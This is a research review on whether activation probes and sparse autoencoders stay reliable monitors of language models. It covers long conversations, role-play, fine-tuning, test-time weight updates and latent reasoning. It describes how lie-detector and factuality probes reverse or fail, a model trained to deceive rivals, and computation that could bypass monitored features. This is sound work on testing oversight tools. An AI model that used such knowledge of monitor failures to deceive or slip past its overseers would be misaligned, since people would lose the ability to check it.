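Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the correct answer was reversed. This balanced the answers, so a probe couldn't succeed only by telling "yes" from "no". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", covered basic science and the model's identity. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

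They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with each answer already filled in, and recorded its activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. A logistic regression probe trained on 90% of the generic questions learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise how well it did so, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's output before conversion to a probability, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the non-factual one. If the probe's output is 3 for the factual answer and −2 for the other, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these outputs to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. In one conversation, all the outputs drifted towards non-factual, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could make errors even where the margin stayed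 positive.

In a preliminary test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of false answers followed. The margin on science questions became negative. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day versions of the generic questions, still labelled by their real answers.

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was the exchange about machine consciousness that produced the reversal described earlier. In the other, the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The chakra conversation had the same effect. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed positive. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions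 in these conversations, which favoured stable results on those questions, but the pattern also held across most later layers.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how many it got right:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
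| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is the stronger evidence, because the "factual" answer to a question about machine consciousness is itself disputed.

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. Science fiction stories had much less effect, though one about a language model becoming conscious changed the readings somewhat more than one about a civilisation inside the sun, which changed them very little. The 12B version of Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B showed a reversal on opposite day, but its answers about consciousness were close to chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it further.

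The steering experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer, which predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" with no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation, so a successful check in one long context doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

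Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts. They read the factuality probe after the answer, so they couldn't test whether the representation it measures causes the answer. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also didn't find the mechanism behind the reversal.

### Did the direction change its meaning?

One possible explanation is that the model still represents the truth about chakras, but along a different direction. If so, a new probe fitted within the conversation should find that direction. The original probe still classified generic questions correctly in the same context, so any change in the original direction's meaning must apply only to certain topics.

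Some evidence suggests that context can rotate such directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. They defined a statement's truth vector as the difference between the activations for its true and false completions. The vectors computed with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in middle layers, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

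However, for any one statement, this vector is also, apart from its sign, the difference between supporting and refuting the statement. The sign is the same with and without the passage, so it doesn't affect the angle. The direction that rotated could therefore represent agreement rather than truth.

Context can also correctly change a probe's reading of a statement. For example, whether to judge "the children are wet" true of a picture depends on what the text has said about the picture. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes responded to relevant premises but often also to irrelevant ones. Moving a premise's activation along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading of the next statement, which is evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences from context.

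Another possibility is that the representation is curved. Suppose a model stores a quantity s as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos s and sin s. Near s = 0, sin s rises with s, so a linear probe trained there would rely on it. Beyond 90 degrees, sin s falls as s rises, so the probe's output would fall too, even though the model encodes s the same way throughout. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports substantial curvature when the statistics of the input change over time, and concludes that straight directions are often inadequate. Its experiments cover only numerical inputs, so they don't show that factuality is curved in this way.

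### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. If so, the readings should change with the speaker even when the topic stays the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The explanation also fits the weak effect of the stories, which the model told without taking part in them.

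In another test, the researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but not fully. The margin for generic questions fell even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the probe wasn't just tracking which answer the model would give.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with this. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to score claims that these people would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". With a system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every test. The probe scored claims the character would have believed as slightly less false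 than similar claims the character would have rejected, but still as false, so a monitor based on it would have flagged them.

The difference doesn't seem to come from where each study applied its probe. Sturgeon and colleagues applied theirs to statements in the user's turn, and Lampinen and colleagues applied theirs to the model's own answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's turn made little difference. The studies also used different models and probes, and a short prompt may have less effect than a conversation that develops a claim over many turns. Running both probes on the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

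### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

A probe can learn a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. Such a probe should fail where that correlation doesn't hold, even in a short prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They first compared truthful answers under an ordinary assistant prompt with false answers under a persona prompt. A probe could pass this test by detecting which prompt was used, so they then placed both the truthful and false answers after the same persona prompt.

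They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and for a new one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means complete reversal:

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
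|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is trained on the statements in chat format plus questions for which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. Its AUC was at least 0.900 on every persona test for each of three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

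This training resembles Lampinen and colleagues' use of opposite day, but their probe still reversed on the same version of Gemma. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads a different token, the one that ends the model's turn, and they tested it only on single questions. They leave long conversations to future work, so it is unknown whether their probe would reverse in the chakras conversation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can reverse while the truth remains readable. In a game, a model is supposed to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those cases can't distinguish them. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the expected answer must sum to 1.

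In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted only on ally examples had an AUC of 0.006 for truth when tested on rival examples. A probe fitted on both reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the true bit value, so the result shows only that the truth was still readable from the model's activations.

The same reasoning helps to interpret the opposite-day training. Suppose someone asks whether the Earth is round or flat:

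| Speaker | Real answer | What the role believes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | round | round | round |
| Assistant told to lie | round | round | flat |
| Honest flat-earther | round | flat | flat |
| Flat-earther told to lie | round | flat | round |

Ordinary prompts cover only the first row. Training a probe on opposite-day prompts as well adds the second row, where the truth and the expected answer differ. In both rows, the role's beliefs still match reality, so the probe could have learned "true according to the current role". Its scores would then reverse in the chakras conversation even though its direction had kept that meaning throughout. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Von Klinski and colleagues' probe had the same ambiguity in its training and still scored 1.000 on a test with personas who privately held false beliefs.

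### Emotions across a story

In one study of emotions, the model's state changed over the course of a story, but the direction for each emotion appeared to keep its meaning. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone. On new stories, a single probe for each emotion tracked the ratings as they rose and fell, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

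These probes had an easier task than the factuality probe. They were trained on every stage of 2,500 stories, whereas Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on an empty context and opposite day. The stories were also short. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, an account of the same study, cites the probes' accuracy as a reason to trust the model's ratings as a sign of what it believes. But the probes were trained to predict those ratings, so if the model's idea of sadness changed during a story, the probes' predictions could change with it and still look accurate.

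Steering along the directions changed the ratings, often for related emotions too. For example, steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings. With the probe directions, steering at a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected the change, but steering at seven layers at once worked.

### How history holds a model in place

A conversation can also keep a model behaving in the same way without changing what any direction means. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this persistence for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in simulated 20-turn conversations. The researchers added the probability that a behaviour occurs again if it occurred in the previous turn to the probability that it stays absent if it was absent in the previous turn. If the previous turn has no influence, the two add up to 1. Across three open models, the sum averaged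 1.31 and was highest for refusal, at nearly 1.6.

Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the average hidden states with and without each behaviour. Across models and datasets, larger angles were correlated with more persistent behaviour (rank correlation 0.78), which they describe as a "geometric trap". But when they shuffled the topics, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle isn't enough to make a behaviour persist.

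Much of the persistence may have come from the order of the questions. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so one harmful request often followed another, and a model that treated each separately would still refuse several in a row. When they held the question fixed and varied only the earlier conversation in Llama, the sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, so history still had an effect, though apparently a smaller one.

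Steering can also weaken over a conversation for reasons unrelated to meaning, so a drop in success doesn't show that the direction has changed its meaning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several methods on Qwen3-8B over 20 turns. With a standard method that adds a fixed vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. The steered text stays in the model's memory, so each turn builds on the effects of earlier steering. Success with a system prompt also fell, from 91% to 71%.

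### What would settle the dispute

In a decisive experiment, researchers would ask the model the same questions after, say, 10, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The preceding text would argue for a false claim in some trials and be unrelated text of the same length in others, to separate the effect of content from that of distance. At each depth, they would test all four speakers in the round-or-flat example to measure truth, the role's beliefs and the expected answer separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) already includes deception tests of up to 190,011 tokens, but in most of them a system prompt instructs the model to be honest or to deceive, so a probe might succeed by detecting that instruction.

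The experiment would also need to compare the original probe with new ones fitted at each depth. In Jayabahu's tests on 14 versions of a prompt, refitting the probe each time gave AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The refitted probes alone would have suggested a large change in the model. But on another task, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. If the original probe fails at 10,000 tokens and a new one works, the truth is still readable, but along a different direction.

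Finally, the representation that the probe reads needs a causal check at each depth. Researchers could shift the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token along the factuality direction and see whether the model then defends or retracts the answer. If the direction keeps its meaning, the same shift should have the same effect at every depth. They would need to test both true and false answers, since a shift that always favours defending would otherwise look like a change in factuality. A good probe can still fail this check. In the deceptive Gemma model, steering along the direction that separated true from false perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

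## Do probes and features survive when the weights change?

A conversation changes a model's activations but not its weights. Developers change the weights when they fine-tune or compress a released model, and they may keep using the old probes and SAEs afterward. Some results suggest that a simple correction makes an old tool usable again, while others suggest that the information it detected can disappear.

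In the scalar model h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t, retraining can break a probe in a way that rescaling fixes or in a way that no new threshold fixes. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the rule "h is above 1.9" detects that the input has been on (x = 1) for about five steps. If retraining doubles b, every state doubles and h passes 1.9 after one step, but halving each state before applying the rule fixes this. If retraining instead raises a to 0.9, no threshold works. Five 1s in a row take the state from 0 to 4.1, but a long run of 1s takes it close to 10, and a single 0 then lowers it only to about 9. Any threshold low enough to accept 4.1 would also accept a sequence in which the input has just gone off.

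### Drift that realignment can undo

The probes that fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in Dingeto's experiments were repairable. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations h′ to the old ones:

h ≈ A·h′ + c

The frozen probe then takes A·h′ + c as input instead of h′. Fitting the map required about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels, and the map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases.

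Restricting the map shows how training changed the representation. A rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, recovered only about half of what was lost, so training did more than rotate the representation. Full recovery needed a change of rank 16 to 64 that also stretched or skewed the activations, while maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing.

The models Dingeto trained have at most 160 million parameters. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a prompt that looks unsafe really is unsafe. Duan applied three kinds of update: quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank change to its weights; and QLoRA, which does the same to a quantized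 model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

These losses are much smaller than a fall to near chance. The difference may arise because Duan's fine-tuning made a rank-16 change to fully trained models, whereas Dingeto fitted probes to models still in training. But AUC understates the practical damage. The median AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, yet the share of cases they caught fell by 12 percentage points at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 8% of the probes for prompts that only look unsafe.

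Duan also found that most of the information was still there. In 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Realignment without labels passed Duan's repair test in all 111 cases that needed it, but the test was easy to pass. It required only a repaired AUC above 0.70, and about 86% of the fine-tuned probes scored at least that without repair. The scores are better evidence. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

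### Probes that read distances

Realignment requires someone to notice the update and still have the old model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to build probes that need less repair. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles.

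They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on refusals and measured how much AUC the frozen probes lost:

| Probe | Loss on the 3B model | Loss on the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Angles, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Angles, six layers joined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

On the 7B model, the angles helped only when the researchers combined six layers, so the benefit may come largely from using more layers. A comparison with an ordinary probe on the same six layers would help test this.

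Computing the anchors with the updated model as well tests whether fine-tuning only rotated the activations, because a rotation would leave every angle unchanged. The single-layer probes on the 7B model still lost 0.033 to 0.067 in this test, which agrees with Dingeto's finding that rotation accounts for only part of the drift.

The losses of the ordinary probes also complicate Duan's ranking. Both studies used XSTest, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, and tested Qwen2.5-7B. Duan's probes for this task were the most stable of the four kinds, with a median loss of 0.005 across all updates, while Bakker and Louizos's lost around ten times as much. A probe that survives one fine-tuning run may therefore fail after another with a similar purpose.

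### Forgetting

A realigned linear probe is still a linear probe on the new activations, so it can't do better than the best fresh one, and if fresh probes fail, realignment will too. Dingeto made fresh probes degrade by training Pythia-160M with extra outputs that kept 64 chosen words readable from its activations, then continuing training without those outputs. Before the change, fresh probes could detect whether one of these words had appeared recently with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary version of the model. Without the extra outputs, the AUC of fresh probes fell to 0.83 to 0.85 within 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000. Using the extra outputs at every tenth step kept it at 0.85 to 0.90.

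Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a geometric account of such losses. They treat each feature i as a vector φ_i in activation space, whose length shows how strongly the model stores the feature. Training can rotate or rescale this vector. How well a linear readout can recover the feature depends on its allocated capacity:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

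Two perpendicular features of length 1 each have a capacity of 1. If training rotates them to 60 degrees apart, the capacity of each falls to 0.8. If one then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers can't recover lost capacity. But if a feature rotates without overlapping any other, it keeps its full capacity, and only the readout has to change. The formula ignores noise, so a very short feature that doesn't overlap any other still counts as fully readable.

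Masip and colleagues used a small linear model to find which new tasks cause the most forgetting. If the new task doesn't activate a feature, the feature's vector gets no gradient. The vector then stays the same unless training uses weight decay, a common setting that gradually shrinks weights. The largest changes occur when the new task activates an old feature together with others but requires it to push the prediction in the opposite direction. If this holds in language models, how long a probe keeps working depends partly on whether the fine-tuning data activate the feature it reads.

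### Frozen SAEs after fine-tuning

SAEs raise a harder version of the problem because they read thousands of features at once, most of them without labels to check against. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after, both directly and through an SAE trained on the original model. The table shows the cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26, where 1 means no change in direction:

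| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The tool-calling model was trained on only 50 examples and the others on 2,000. Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its output must come from the model. That is true, but a small change in the model can cause a large change in the output. These SAEs set a feature to zero if it falls below a threshold. Suppose two perpendicular features have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their strengths from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1. The raw activations before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the SAE outputs have a similarity of 0, because only the first feature is active before the change and only the second after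 it. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop in similarity comes from features crossing the threshold.

The similarity scores also don't show whether a feature has changed or the SAE no longer fits. If the model now represents cooking in fewer texts, the SAE should reconstruct the activations as well as before, using different features. If the model still represents cooking but along another direction, the old SAE's cooking feature will activate weakly and its reconstruction error should rise. Realigning the activations should then restore the feature. Training a new SAE is a less reliable check, because separate runs can produce different features even on the same model, as Young found with WriteSAE. Adding the old direction to the fine-tuned model's activations would test whether it still has the same causal effect on the text.

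Chopra also concludes that safety training acts on unusually early layers. At layer 7, three of the main directions of change from safety training switched an exceptionally large number of features on or off, compared with one direction for each of the other tasks. But for safety training, as for the other tasks, both similarity measures fell most at layer 22, so the evidence for an unusually early effect is mixed.

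### Adapting the dictionary

Instead of mapping activations back to the old model, an analyst can move the SAE's dictionary to match the new activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, do this for a model with fixed weights whose input data change, for example to another language. They measure the mismatch as

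Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where Π_new projects onto the directions in which the new activations are largest, and Π_dict projects onto the main directions of the dictionary. They prove that the avoidable part of the projection error lies between two multiples of Δ². In two dimensions, suppose the activations have a mean square of 4 along their main direction and 1 across it. A one-direction dictionary that is 30 degrees off then has an error of 1.75 instead of the minimum of 1.

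The method has two steps, neither of which needs labels or gradient training:

1. Rotate the dictionary into the main directions of the new activations, choosing the rotation that changes it least.
2. Refit the dictionary to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for moving away from the rotated version.

Lim and colleagues report that, in tests of causal faithfulness, correcting the SAE's dictionary matched or beat every method that required training, including retraining the SAE on the new data. They leave the encoder unchanged, so the same input activates the same features as before, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. After a weight change, the old encoder may also fail to detect a feature in the new activations. Correcting the dictionary can't recover that feature, whereas realignment corrects the activations before they enter the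 encoder.

### Penalising drift during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to prevent the drift. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, use a frozen SAE to measure how far each feature moves from its reference value:

d_i = average of |f_i(current model) − f_i(reference)|

They then train the model on the new task under two constraints. Features to be preserved may drift by at most a set limit, and features that the new task uses must move by at least a set amount, so that the model still learns. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the square of each violation. With a drift limit of 0.1, for example, a drift of 0.3 exceeds the limit by 0.2 and adds a penalty proportional to 0.04, while a drift of 0.08 adds nothing.

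One version stores activations from 200 sequences per earlier task and keeps all features stable on them. Another stores no earlier data and preserves the features the new task doesn't use. However, it measures their drift only on the new task's text, so they could still change on other text.

The older method, elastic weight consolidation, protects individual weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In Ning and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, protecting weights restricted other tasks' features 91% to 96% as much as the features of the task being protected. Protecting SAE features instead restricted other tasks' features only 43% to 61% as much.

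This training is meant to preserve abilities, but it should also help keep old probes and SAEs valid. The risk is that the model could change in the part of the activation that the frozen SAE doesn't reconstruct, while every monitored feature stays within its budget. Dingeto raises a similar concern, that a model's computation could bypass a monitored subspace.

### Features that appear and vanish

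Crosscoders avoid fitting a tool to one version and carrying it to another. A checkpoint crosscoder learns one dictionary for several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, with a separate encoder and decoder for each:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c·x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c·f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation of checkpoint c on a given token, and f holds the feature strengths that all checkpoints share. Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's strength times the length of its decoder vectors. Because each checkpoint has its own decoder, a feature can change direction between checkpoints and still count as the same feature.

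In the pretraining study *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut applied this to three language models with about a billion parameters each. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms. They then divided the size of each feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all checkpoints. Effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would give shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

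Pythia-1B learned most of this grammar early, with accuracy rising from about chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. The features that mattered at 1 billion tokens often detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans". A feature for plural nouns describing people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A preposition detector had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In the multilingual model BLOOM, separate features for individual languages were gradually replaced by shared ones, especially among languages written in the Latin script.

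Many features appeared or lost importance between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume from stable test scores that an old feature dictionary still fits the model. The timing of these changes is only roughly known, since each crosscoder compared just two or three checkpoints, and the effects were estimated from gradients, not measured by removing each feature. On a given text, a crosscoder feature also has the same strength at every checkpoint. If a feature responds to different texts at two checkpoints, the crosscoder has to blend the two versions into one feature or represent them as separate features, which could look like one feature vanishing and another appearing.

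### Weights that change while the model reads

Some models update part of their weights on every text they read, using the ordinary training rule:

θ′ = θ − η∇L

Here L is the model's error on the text so far and η is the step size. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the error in predicting the next token as L. The updated weights store what the model has read, so they serve as a hidden state.

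With a single weight, the two are the same thing. Suppose a model predicts the next value y from the current value x as w·x, and its error is ½(w·x − y)². The update is then

w′ = w − η(w·x − y)·x = (1 − ηx²)·w + ηx·y

This is the scalar model with w as the hidden state, y as the input, a = 1 − ηx² and b = ηx. With η = 0.5 and x = 1, each update keeps half of the old weight and adds half of y. We can describe w as either a weight or a state. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) describes such fast weights as both part of the model's state and the parameters of a predictor that the model trains as it reads. The slow parameters, which control how the model makes and uses these updates, stay fixed during use.

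Tandon and colleagues note that the linear version of this kind of learning, with keys as inputs and values as targets, gives DeltaNet. Young's method, WriteSAE, breaks down the state of DeltaNet's gated relative into features, so it already interprets simple fast weights. But it relies on each write being added to the state and read out linearly. Tandon and colleagues' own model updates nonlinear feed-forward layers. One update can change how such a layer responds to everything that follows, so its effect doesn't split neatly into separate writes.

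Their design does limit where probes can become outdated. The model updates only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks, once every 1,000 tokens or so. A probe in the first three quarters therefore reads activations produced by fixed weights, but it can't detect what the later layers have stored in their fast weights. A probe in the last quarter reads activations from weights that change about 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens, and the changes differ for each text. To realign that probe, an analyst could run the same text through the original weights and pair the resulting activations with those from the updated weights, but a map fitted on one document might not suit the next.

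Kim and Kothari's training questions would be a useful test for such probes, because the right answer is known at every point. If a key moves from the pantry to the bedroom, a correct reading of the fast weights should change at that moment and then stay the same through thousands of tokens of other events. Kim and Kothari test whether the model can answer such questions. A correct answer shows that the model can access the fact, but not how the weights store it.

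### Measuring a probe's half-life

Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different updates and compare the model only before and after them. Developers could instead report how long their probes last, for instance as the number of training steps until a frozen probe loses half of its advantage over chance. A probe that starts at an AUC of 0.95 reaches that point when its AUC falls to 0.725. Dingeto's measurements allow a rough estimate of this kind for fresh probes. The advantage that the extra outputs gave over the ordinary model had fallen by more than half at 250 steps, so its half-life was less than 250 steps.

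At each saved checkpoint, a study would need to score the frozen probe, the realigned probe and a fresh one on the same labelled examples. If only the frozen probe fails, realignment is enough. If only the fresh probe works, the information is still readable, but new labels are needed. If all three fail, no linear probe will help. The frozen probe should also keep its original alarm threshold, because AUC doesn't change when every score moves up or down together.

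The updates should be ones developers make in practice, including reinforcement learning and repeated fine-tuning, with several runs of each to show how much half-lives vary. For SAEs, researchers could use the same checkpoints to measure reconstruction error and the effect of steering along selected features. For fast weights, the natural unit of half-life is tokens read, and researchers would have to measure it across many documents because each one trains the model differently.

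## Can the steps of latent reasoning be read?

When a language model reasons in writing, people can read its steps, even if the text doesn't fully match what the model computed. A latent reasoning model reasons in its activations and writes only the answer. To check its steps, researchers have to decode them from the activations, and they have no transcript to compare the result with.

Looped transformers are one kind of latent reasoning model. Another kind, which includes Coconut and CODI, produces a series of "continuous thoughts" before it answers. At each thought, the model uses its own final-layer activation as the next input, where an ordinary model would use a word.

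### Decoding a loop

A looped language model often has three parts. The prelude, a few layers that run once, turns the text into activations. A block of layers then runs repeatedly, and in many designs it receives the prelude's output on every pass, which researchers call input injection. The coda turns the last state into a prediction. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers. With 16 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4·16 + 2 = 68 layers.

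A researcher can decode the state after any pass. If a model solves 2·3 + 1 step by step, the state should decode to 6 after an early pass and 7 after a later one. Researchers use probes and the logit lens for this. For models with a coda, they also use the coda lens, which runs the state through the coda before the output layer.

The choice of decoder can change the result. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic questions and decoded the output of each looped layer. At the fourth looped layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens produced digits from the same activations. The pattern reversed at the first looped layer, where the logit lens produced mostly digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". An intermediate result may therefore be present even if a decoder doesn't show it.

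### Loops that settle into a cycle

One reason to think the steps can be read is that many looped models behave very regularly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models (Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae 770M and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a looped design) on 256 school mathematics problems. They treated the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. In three models the states approached it quickly, but in Ouro they kept drifting.

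Each layer in the loop has its own fixed point, so the state ends up repeating a cycle. For example, if the first layer in a loop halves the state and the second adds 3, the state settles into alternating between 3 and 6. Once the state repeats a cycle, each layer also has the same attention pattern on every pass.

Blayney and colleagues then compared the loops with ordinary transformers. In an ordinary transformer, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the next-word prediction. They measured mixing by how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, the middle stage by how well probes could answer multiple-choice questions, and the last stage by the accuracy of the logit lens. In most of the models, each pass through the loop repeated stages of an ordinary transformer. For example, Ouro's mixing pattern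 resembled that of ordinary Llama models, but Huginn's matched no known model.

This regularity lets an analyst expect a layer to do the same kind of work on every pass, but it doesn't show what the model has worked out after each one. Convergence can even be evidence against a long chain of reasoning, because a state that has stopped changing can't be adding steps. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose for about ten passes and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

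They also have preliminary evidence that unstable models fail when they run for more passes than in training. In a small version of Parcae, they replaced the matrix that carries the state from one pass to the next with a single number ρ. In the scalar model with a = ρ, b = 1 and a constant input of 2, a state that starts at 0 settles at 2.67 if ρ is 0.25. If ρ is 1, it reaches 32 after 16 passes and 256 after 128, far outside the range the later layers processed in training. The real models were trained with at most 16 passes. When they ran for longer, the one with ρ = 0.25 repeated the same stages and still predicted text about equally well. In the one with ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. An analysis of what each layer of an unstable model does within the trained range therefore may not hold beyond it.

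### A staircase of intermediate answers

To test whether passes correspond to steps of reasoning, researchers need a task with known intermediate answers. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small looped models a shuffled list of links that join 16 nodes in a circle. Each model had to follow a given number of links from a given node and name the node it reached. Training rewarded only the written text, not the intermediate nodes.

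The researchers trained a probe for each intermediate node at every layer. In a model that loops four layers eight times, the nodes became decodable in order, about one per pass. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers failed the task at the same learning rate but usually solved it at a lower one. On four-link questions, none of the nodes were decodable in its first 25 layers, but all of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30.

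The rate of progress depended on the number of passes available. A model with only four passes followed several links within a single pass, so decoding only at the end of each pass would have missed some of its steps. In one of three runs with 16 passes, the model reached the right answer although the probes never detected nodes 2 to 7, so the staircase is common on this task but not guaranteed.

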